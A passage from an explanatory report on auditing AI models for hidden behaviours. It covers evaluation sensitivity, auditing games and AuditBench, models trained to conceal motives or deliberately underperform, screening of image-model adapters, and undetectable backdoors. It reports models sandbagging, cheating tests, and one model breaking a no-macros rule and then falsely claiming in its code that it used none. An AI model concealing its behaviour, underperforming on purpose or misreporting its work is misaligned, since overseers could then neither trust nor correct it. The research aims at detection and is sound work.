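and report the median of the $S_j$ with, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles. A reader can then see whether a two-point lead over another model means anything. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows why the published figure can't stand in for the median. Among embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, some published scores lay near the top of the range over prompts and others near the bottom.

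An auditor doesn't have to ask every question in every wording, which would take a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the missing results from patterns across questions and wordings. On the knowledge test MMLU, it accurately estimated the range of scores over 100 prompt templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full.

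If another language model grades the answers, the auditor needs to vary its instructions too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the grader's prompt and found that the share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. An auditor who used hundreds of wordings for the model but only one for the grader would have missed this variation.

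### Finding the prompts on which two models differ

An average over thousands of prompts can also hide the fact that two models disagree badly on one subject. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, look for such subjects without anyone naming them first. The auditor gives both models the same prompts and converts each prompt and each output into an embedding. Two prompt-output pairs count as similar only if their prompts and their outputs are both similar:

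$$k\big((t,x),(t',x')\big) = k_T(t,t')\,k_X(x,x').$$

The method summarises each model's pairs in a covariance matrix, $C_X$ for the model under test and $C_Y$ for the reference, and subtracts one from the other:

$$\Lambda = C_X - \eta\, C_Y,$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the reference. The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ with the largest positive eigenvalues point to groups of pairs that are more common in the tested model.

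In an idealised case with $\eta = 1$, suppose 10% of the prompts ask for a nurse. For those prompts, the tested model draws a woman 70% of the time and the reference model 50%, and their outputs are otherwise distributed the same way. The group "nurse, woman" then has an eigenvalue of $0.1 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.02$, and an auditor who reads the prompts in that group learns that the difference concerns nurses.

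In a test with a known answer, the researchers used 20 prompts for grey or coloured digits and made the two sets of images differ on ten of them, and the method ranked those ten highest. In a comparison of two image generators on nine occupations, the models differed most on nurses and very little on judges. On 20,000 trivia questions, the method showed that Qwen 3 tended to answer "Morgan Freeman" to questions about actors, including who played Jessie in *Saved by the Bell*, and "Franklin D. Roosevelt" to questions about presidents. Gemma 3, the reference, gave more varied answers, though several were also wrong.

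A full calculation on 10,000 prompts took 903 seconds, and an approximate version took between 8 and 158 seconds, depending on its precision. The auditor needs only one output per prompt, but both models must receive the same mix of prompts. The embeddings must also capture the difference between the models' outputs. A text embedding might represent a secure program and an insecure one almost identically, and the company would then learn nothing about the security of its assistant's code.

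Rare differences are even harder for PromptSplit to find. In the idealised case, a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000 has an eigenvalue of at most 0.0001, while the four eigenvalues reported for the occupations range from 0.016 to 0.065. PromptSplit is therefore much better at finding subjects on which two models routinely differ than at finding a backdoor that few prompts trigger.

### Classifying a system from its answers

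If the auditor already has similar systems with known properties, answers can do the job that activations do in Gaussian probing. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, ask every system the same $m$ queries, embed the answers, and measure the distance between two systems $f$ and $f'$ as

$$d_Q(f,f') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q \in Q} d^2\big(P_f(q),P_{f'}(q)\big)},$$

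where $P_f(q)$ is the distribution of a system's embedded answers to query $q$. They turn these distances into a point for each system and train a classifier on the points.

A query helps only if the two kinds of system tend to answer it differently. The paper calls such queries "signal" and irrelevant ones "orthogonal". If two systems differ by 0.3 on one query, adding three queries on which they agree halves the distance to 0.15. The researchers tested the method on three audits:

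| What the auditor wants to know | Systems | Signal queries | Irrelevant queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the fine-tuning data include politics? | 100 adapters for a small Qwen model | Politics | Topics absent from all the training data |
| Do hidden instructions favour natural remedies and similar advice? | 100 configurations of Mistral Small | Requests for recommendations | Factual questions |
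| Can the system read restricted company files? | 120 configurations of Ministral 8B | Finance and staff matters | General company questions |

Signal queries worked best in all three audits, but even irrelevant queries beat guessing on average. This fits the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces on unrelated text, although only the first audit involved fine-tuning.

An auditor may not know which queries are relevant, so Helm and colleagues estimate relevance from how the labelled systems' answers vary. On the restricted files, ten of the queries chosen this way brought the error close to zero, but it stayed above 10% with about 20 of the queries judged irrelevant. The selection was crude, since its agreement with the researchers' own division into signal and irrelevant queries was only 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

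They also prove a bound on the probability that $m$ queries leave even the best classifier no better than guessing. If the systems differ in $r$ independent ways, and a random query has at most a probability $\rho$ of being uninformative about any one of them, this probability is at most $r\rho^m$, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled systems grows. With $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.7$, ten queries bring the first term down to 2.8%. Doing better than guessing is a low standard, though, and in simulations no number of queries made up for having too few labelled systems. The company would need dozens of assistants known to have the hidden behaviour and dozens known not to, which is hardly possible when it doesn't know what the behaviour is.

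### What a fixed list of prompts misses

Developers often test image models for bias with a fixed list of prompts such as "A photo of the face of a doctor, a person". Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a language model write prompts that don't mention gender, one token at a time, and steered it towards prompts likely to produce mostly men or mostly women. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, looks for the prompt $s$ that maximises

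$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{man} \mid s, \text{noise}_i)\right),$$

or the same with "woman". The first term keeps the prompt natural. The second averages the judgement of a small classifier over $K$ runs of the image model, and $\lambda$ sets its influence. The classifier reads the image model's activations, so the search needs more than outputs, but anyone can use the resulting prompts.

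The table compares the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version that other researchers fine-tuned to reduce bias. The last two rows use separate prompts written to produce images of men and images of women.

| Prompts | Original: men | Debiased: men | Original: women | Debiased: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 53% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 27% | 36% |
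| Language model told to be subtly biased | 85% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | 91% | 76% | 66% | 42% |

The original model looks balanced on the fixed list only because it draws some of the listed occupations mostly as men and others mostly as women. The debiased model really is more balanced on prompts of that form, but the bias returns with longer descriptions. For the original model, adding "focusing intently" to "artist" raised the share of men from 58% to 79%.

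The search contributed less than the jump from 49% to 76% suggests. Simply telling a language model to write subtly biased prompts gave 73%, which is well within the margins of error of 76%. For women, the searched prompts did worse on the debiased model than the fixed list. The search made a clearer difference on the original model, where it raised the share of women to 66%, compared with 46% for the biased instructions.

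These percentages don't estimate what ordinary users see, because Plitsis and colleagues selected the prompts for their effect. A search can prove that natural-sounding prompts that elicit strong bias exist, but the auditor has to sample real prompts to learn how often people type them.

### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

Suppose the assistant misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000. A test of 1,000 independent prompts will then miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor needs

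$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000.$$

The same calculation in reverse gives an upper limit on the rate of bad answers after a clean test. If $n$ prompts produce no bad answers, the highest rate $q$ that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so $q \approx 3/n$. After 1,000 clean prompts, the rate could be as high as 0.3%. After 30,000, it could still be one in 10,000. At that rate, an assistant that receives ten million prompts a day would misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

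This limit applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. If a behaviour never appeared in the 16,000 texts from one of Kwon and Zou's models, its rate is probably below about one in 5,300 for those 36 openings at those settings. The model could still have a backdoor that works only when users mention a certain employer.

The prompts also have to be independent. Ten rewordings each of 3,000 requests make 30,000 prompts but cover only 3,000 subjects. They work well for testing whether wording matters for those requests, but they are a poor way to find a trigger that depends on the subject.

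An auditor who suspects a specific problem can get a tighter limit on its rate by sampling only the relevant prompts. Suppose the concern is insecure code, and 1% of real prompts ask for code. If 3,000 randomly chosen coding prompts produce no insecure code, the rate among coding prompts is probably below 0.1%, or one in 100,000 of all prompts. Reaching the same limit by sampling randomly from all prompts would take 300,000 prompts.

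Auditors also have to recognise the bad answers. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a test of 30,000 prompts will produce about three. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would also flag about 300 harmless ones, so a person would have to read roughly 100 flagged answers to find each bad one.

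## Blind tests of language-model auditing tools

A company that has the assistant's files can examine its activations and weights, or it can spend the same effort asking better questions. Researchers compare the two approaches with auditing games. A red team plants a behaviour in a model, and a blue team has to find it without being told what it is, because auditors who know the answer can find support for it almost anywhere. The rules limit the blue team's access, for example to a chat window, the model's activations or its training data. A judge compares the blue team's answer with what the red team planted.

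### One motive behind dozens of habits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early game of this kind. The target model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and four human teams had to find the single motive behind them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams won.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this motive. Its makers trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

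People can't replay the auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later had AI agents play it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to winning.

The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's training data, which included the invented study, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder may have been mainly an indirect way to search the training data, which the company does not have.

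Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reran the game with these autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions and were trained only on general text. An AI auditor with the descriptions but no access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time. Without the descriptions, it found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools.

This is good evidence that activations can reveal information a model doesn't disclose in its answers, but the comparison favoured the new tool in one respect. To win, an auditor had to show that the target had learned that its habits were documented errors in reward models, and the researchers had extended the scoring rules to credit evidence from inside the model. An auditor limited to chat would struggle to show this about a model trained to hide it. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the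 number of odd habits the auditor found. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared internal and prompt-based methods on smaller secrets. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it, then had another language model guess the knowledge from one exchange. The last column of the table covers exchanges in which the auditor asked for the secret directly.

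| Secret | What the auditor knew beforehand | Guesses | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word the model hints at but never says, such as "gold" | There is a secret word | 1 | Nothing worked well |
| An encoded instruction that the model follows but won't decode | The model follows an encoded instruction | 5 | Prefilling and user persona sampling, over 90% |
| The user's gender | The model knows the user's gender | 1, from two options | Prefilling and user persona sampling, over 90% |

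In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The model was trained to keep the secret when replying as the assistant, but this apparently didn't carry over to writing as the user. Both methods work without access to the model's activations, but an ordinary chat website doesn't allow them.

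The internal methods included the Logit Lens and sparse autoencoders. They worked better than the exchange alone for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but the improvement was smaller than with prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret is often missing from its activations. Internal methods helped more on ordinary questions, where a good answer depended on the secret.

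An earlier draft reported a strong result for the secret word using the models' internals. The models in that draft had been trained only on the secret, which left an artificial trace in their activations, similar to the one the Activation Difference Lens reads. When the researchers added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, the advantage disappeared.

The auditors were deliberately weak models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might extract the same secrets through ordinary conversation. The study is therefore better at ranking the methods than at showing that an auditor needs any of them.

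### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

AuditBench, released in February 2026, lets the auditor conduct a whole investigation instead of a single exchange. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

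The researchers trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many models then readily admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers used a program to extract these confessions and a language model to rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten replies, and the rest with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. The models trained with KTO confessed less often.

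The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
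| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. The helper is another language model that writes varied openings, runs them all and returns the results.

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, the Logit Lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. On document-trained models without the KTO penalty, the tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

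These results favour prompting overall, but the lead of the best tool, text completion, comes almost entirely from the models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6% of those without the penalty and 82.6% of those with it. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations, no better than chat alone achieved on the easier half of them. On the harder half, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

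A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when it continues raw text. So text completion may have succeeded largely by recovering the training data, as the sparse autoencoder seems to have done in Anthropic's game. If the stranger trained the assistant on conversations, the company should expect much less from text completion.

Internal tools have also improved since. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an honesty-steering tool that raised the auditor's success rate on the document-trained models to 83–91%. The benchmark's original steering tool had reached 35–39%, below the 42–44% the auditor achieved without steering. The new tool finds the direction for honesty from different examples and applies it differently. This suggests that a low score for one steering tool is weak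 evidence against steering in general.

The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues, which makes a model report its own training, also requires access to the model's weights. They reported that it scored 59% on the full benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal tool. AuditBench now lists 58.0% for text completion, which reduces the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

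### Why a tool can work and still not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal strong evidence without helping the auditor. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The auditor used its tools poorly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper removed both problems by generating the inputs itself.

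Tools could also distract the auditor. Auditors that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as those with chat alone. They found the model that protects animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. They did better on a model that defers to users, finding it in 41 runs compared with 17. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then pursued.

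Finally, the auditor could fail to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding.

In other cases the clue was enough for the auditor to identify the behaviour. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the best prompt-based tools, so several kinds of tool could reveal the information.

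A more capable auditor might use the same clues better, so the rankings may not hold for newer models. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 models, none of which had the KTO penalty. This may partly explain why the tools did badly on models that had it.

### When a model's explanations are false

Prompting has an advantage when the target will tell the truth if asked the right way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found that prompt-only audits did better on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

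In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. To control how the models explained their decisions, the researchers trained some to give the true rule, some to give a false rule based on other information, and some to give no explanation. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

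| What the model learned to say | Decisions only | With the model's explanation | With a sparse autoencoder | With the best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The gradient method estimates how much each piece of information contributes to a decision. It was better than asking the model when the model gave no explanation or a false one, but worse when the model told the truth. The Logit Lens did no better than the sparse autoencoder.

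Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new case $X$. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible auditor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.69), the tool can add at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't help.

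The lower limit is zero because the best possible auditor can ignore a useless tool. The auditor in AuditBench fell short of this ideal, since it sometimes did worse with a tool than without it.

The scores of the internal tools that failed in *Pando* mostly reflected which piece of information was being examined, rather than whether the rule used it. For the Logit Lens, the piece of information accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used it accounted for only about 2%. For the best gradient method, the figures were 3% and 56%. Almost everything in the prompt leaves some trace in the activations, so an internal tool has to detect what affects the model's decision.

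The gains were only 4 to 6 points over seeing the decisions alone, and the test used artificial rules in a model with 2 billion parameters. The auditor also couldn't choose its questions, whereas the company can ask the assistant whatever it likes.

### The same behaviour, taught in different ways

AuditBench's models differ both in how they learned their behaviours and in how strongly they show them. To separate these two factors, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same behaviours, adjusting the methods so that the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

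An auditor with activation oracles identified the planted behaviour from unrelated prompts 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers instead added the behaviour to data from a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating the answers of another model with a planted behaviour. In both cases, the behaviour was about as strong as in the models with the 41.1% rate.

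No single feature of the training explained the differences. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the training data for the submarine habit also changed the results, and some rankings of the training methods reversed on a second base model. A tool's score on one set of planted-behaviour models therefore poorly predicts how it would do on the stranger's assistant. Results on the most realistic versions suggest it would usually do worse.

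An auditor that read only the models' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts found almost nothing, so even 10.8% was an improvement. The study didn't include an auditor that could choose its own questions, so the result does not show that prompting would do better.

### Hints and decoys

Auditors in these tests often know more than the company would. Cywiński and colleagues told theirs what kind of secret to look for, which helps a lot when the secret is one of two genders. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examines models that secretly favoured a particular party. Five fixed prompting techniques detected this only when the auditor knew which party it was. Knowing the condition that switched the loyalty on was not enough. Petri's automated conversations also failed to distinguish these models from ordinary ones.

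This is the clearest failure of prompting in these studies, but the test did not show whether internal tools would have succeeded.

Most games also guarantee that there is something to find, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not. Its red team, at the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

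The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The team classified one model correctly, missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

Taylor and colleagues found the probes more informative than the transcripts. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted to the decoy habits. The team couldn't tell which results to trust, so the probe evidence wasn't good enough to act on.

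With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. A company that only wants its assistant to work properly may not need to know whether the assistant was deliberately underperforming.

### Audits of models in use

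In January 2026, Anthropic tested the procedure it uses to audit its own models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three sabotage models weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the test only checked whether the audit catches an obvious problem.

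A real audit has no planted answer to check against, so auditors have to confirm their findings in some other way. Anthropic got a lead from natural language autoencoders during its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

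Another finding from these audits is harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader. The false line is visible in the code, but the model never wrote about this motive in its answer, so the evidence for it comes from the descriptions.

Such descriptions can be specific to an activation and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used them to score competing accounts of what an activation contained. The true account scored better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

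In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the autoencoders improved on all their tests early in training, but that training them for longer could make them worse on some of the auditing tests. They also developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims.

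## How far a result can be trusted: error rates, unfamiliar models and deliberate evasion

A company that audits one assistant can check a doubtful finding by hand, but a platform that screens every uploaded model has to act on far more results than anyone can check. How much the platform can trust those results depends on the detector's error rates and on how closely new uploads resemble the models used to measure those rates.

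### What one flag is worth

Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 4%, close to the higher of the two rates that Suriyakumar and colleagues reported for FLUX.1-dev, it raises 3,996 false alarms and about 2% of its flags are correct.

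The arithmetic is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds by 100, which raises starting odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 10. If a moderator tests only adapters that somebody has complained about, and half of the complaints are justified, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the same flag is right 99% of the time.

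A second test further multiplies the odds that a flagged adapter is harmful, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful adapters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 1,099 uploads already flagged, it would keep 95 harmful ones and about 10 harmless ones, and miss five harmful ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right.

Independence here means that a harmless adapter wrongly flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other harmless adapter to be wrongly flagged by the second. This is often untrue, because an adapter trained on young-looking adults could easily trigger two detectors of children. If the second test wrongly flags 30% of the first test's false alarms, about 300 of them remain and only 24% of the flags are right. A platform can measure this rate by running the second test on known harmless adapters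 that the first one flagged. Repeating Gaussian probing with fresh noise adds little as a second test, since the same adapter will mostly get the same result. Probing followed by weight classification is more promising. Africa and colleagues found that combining the two improved accuracy on harmless subjects, although that doesn't show how often both wrongly flag the same adapter.

In practice, nobody knows that exactly 100 uploads are harmful, and the flags are a poor way to find out. With $N$ uploads and $F$ flags, the estimated number of harmful ones is

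$$\frac{F - N \times \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}.$$

With 1,099 flags and a false positive rate of 1%, the estimated number of abusive adapters is 100. If the real rate is 1.1%, the estimate falls to about zero. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless adapters, so a platform that reports how much abuse its detector has found should count confirmed cases.

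### Perfect scores on small samples

A detector that catches a share $d$ of harmful adapters will catch all of $n$ independent ones with probability $d^n$. The lowest $d$ that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is therefore

$$d = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Suriyakumar and colleagues reported perfect scores on groups of 18, 34 and 74 abuse adapters. With 95% confidence, these results support detection rates of at least about 85%, 92% and 96%, respectively. One miss among the 74 would have lowered the last figure to about 94%. Pooling the three groups into one sample of 126 would be wrong because each base model had its own classifier.

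Even these limits hold only if the test adapters are independent and typical of what a platform will receive. Suppose ten people made the 74 FLUX.1-dev adapters, and each person's adapters are so alike that the detector catches all of them or none. The test then has only ten independent cases, and a perfect score supports a detection rate of at least 74%. Adapters found through their descriptions or through user reports will also include few from people who hid them well. The researchers have good reasons for not disclosing how their adapters were found, but without that information outsiders can't judge how typical the adapters are.

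False positive rates are easier to measure because harmless adapters are plentiful and legal to possess. For at least half of the flags to be correct in the example above, the false positive rate must be about 0.1% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing about 3,000 harmless adapters and getting no false flags. Someone must also check that the adapters are harmless, because uploaders' labels are unreliable.

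### New base models and combined files

An error rate measured on one base model is weak evidence of the error rate on another. The detector of Africa and colleagues takes 12,480 numbers from each adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83,200 on SDXL and 58,368 on FLUX.1-schnell. If a moderator gives it an adapter for the wrong architecture, the count doesn't match and the software stops, which does no harm.

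A variant with the same architecture is a bigger problem. Pony and Illustrious are popular fine-tuned versions of SDXL, and the institute counted them as part of the SDXL family in its survey. An adapter made for either should fit an SDXL detector, which will return a score whether or not its error rates still apply. Suriyakumar and colleagues list the exact starting model as one of the complications their controlled experiments removed. A platform should therefore measure error rates separately for each popular variant and have the software report "not tested" for the rest.

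A detector's results also depend on which parts of the model an uploader trains. In the institute's survey, 49.5% of the adapters with detailed training headers had changes to the text encoder, which the institute's weight detector doesn't read. Most of these adapters probably changed the image network as well, so the detector could still score them, but it may miss part of what they learned.

Flagging unusual adapters may not catch a new kind of harmful content when the auditor has no examples of it. Africa and colleagues tested this approach by leaving one subject category out and measuring how far its adapters lay from all the others. The AUROC was 0.96 for textures and 0.92 for scenes, but 0.49 for faces sorted by age, which is no better than guessing. The method detects adapters with distinctive subjects, and there is no reason to expect harmful adapters to be the most distinctive.

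Neither group tested several adapters loaded together. A site with 100,000 adapters has about 5 billion possible pairs, even before anyone varies the strength of each adapter, so screening at upload can't cover them all. If the site also runs an image generator, it can audit the combination a user has loaded, but it can't audit combinations people make at home after downloading the files. Merged models pose the same problem in a single file. Africa and colleagues also leave repeatedly fine-tuned adapters to future work.

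### Abilities that nobody trained directly

The experiments by Creţu and colleagues on filtered training data show that a model can produce things it was not trained on. Their main experiment is imperfect evidence of this because the filter missed some pictures of children. The best method they tried detected 93.9% of such pictures in a labelled sample, and they estimate that at least 9,800 remained in the smaller of their two training sets, so the filtered models were still trained on some.

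To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the model was trained. They prompted the model with the character's name and with 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, five times each, and the character never appeared.

They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito from an image search and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. One of the researchers reported that 87 of 100 images showed the character with glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85. In both tests, they trained the text encoder as well as the image network. When they trained only the image network on the scrambled name, the model could draw the character in a forest but did not reliably add the glasses.

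The 200 pictures presumably showed few characters in glasses, if any. An audit would then correctly find that nobody had trained the model on Sprigatito wearing glasses, even though the model would produce that picture more than 80% of the time. It could do so because fine-tuning added the character to a model that could already draw glasses.

The neighbour's adapter could combine with a base model's ability to draw nudity in the same way. An audit can find only her face in the adapter, so a platform that wants to prevent such combinations needs a rule about what adapters depict, such as a ban on adapters of private individuals without their consent. This rule is broader than a ban on sexual content and would prohibit many adapters that nobody would have misused.

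### Careless, cautious and determined uploaders

The chance of catching a harmful upload also depends on how hard the uploader has tried to avoid detection. A careless uploader trains an adapter in the usual way and perhaps gives it a vague title. A cautious one changes the file's surface features, such as its description, its trigger word or the overall size of its weights. A determined one knows how the audit works and trains the adapter to pass it.

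| Uploader | Existing tests | How well they cover the case |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Yuan and colleagues' 690 Civitai adapters; the 126 abuse adapters | Fairly well, for the base models tested |
| Cautious | Rescaling by Suriyakumar and colleagues; rescaling, noise, lower precision and hidden triggers by Africa and colleagues | Partly, and mostly on harmless subjects |
| Determined | Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoor trained to resemble a clean model; a few tests on other methods | Poorly |

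The tests of hidden triggers are hard to interpret as evidence about deliberate evasion, because nobody had trained those adapters to deceive an auditor who reads the weights. Africa and colleagues could tell the hidden adapters from the open ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, which suggests that hiding from one kind of audit left traces that another could detect. However, the hidden adapters had also been trained on extra ordinary pictures, and the classifier may have detected the effect of that extra training instead.

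The same researchers tested whether they could distinguish adapters trained partly on faces from adapters trained on none. They achieved an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up 5–10% of the training pictures, and perfect separation when faces made up half. This is reassuring about detecting small amounts of a subject, but a screen with an AUROC of 0.80 would either miss many cases or raise many false alarms.

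There is little evidence about uploaders determined to evade detection, and some of it will stay private because researchers have good reason to withhold evasion techniques that work, as Africa and colleagues did. A published robustness score is therefore likely to be too favourable. A platform should have a trusted team attack its detector and measure recall on the results. It should also keep the detector's scores private, because an uploader who can see them could use them to improve the next attempt.

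Screening can be worthwhile even if determined uploaders get through, because many people who share harmful models may never try to evade a detector, and those who do will have to work harder. But recall measured on models from uploaders who don't try to evade detection should not be assumed to hold for those who do.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Better detectors cannot remove every risk, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assuming that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are hard. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

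Formally, honest training produces a classifier $h$ that answers $1$ or $-1$. The dishonest firm produces another classifier $\tilde h$ together with a key. The key lets it turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ for which

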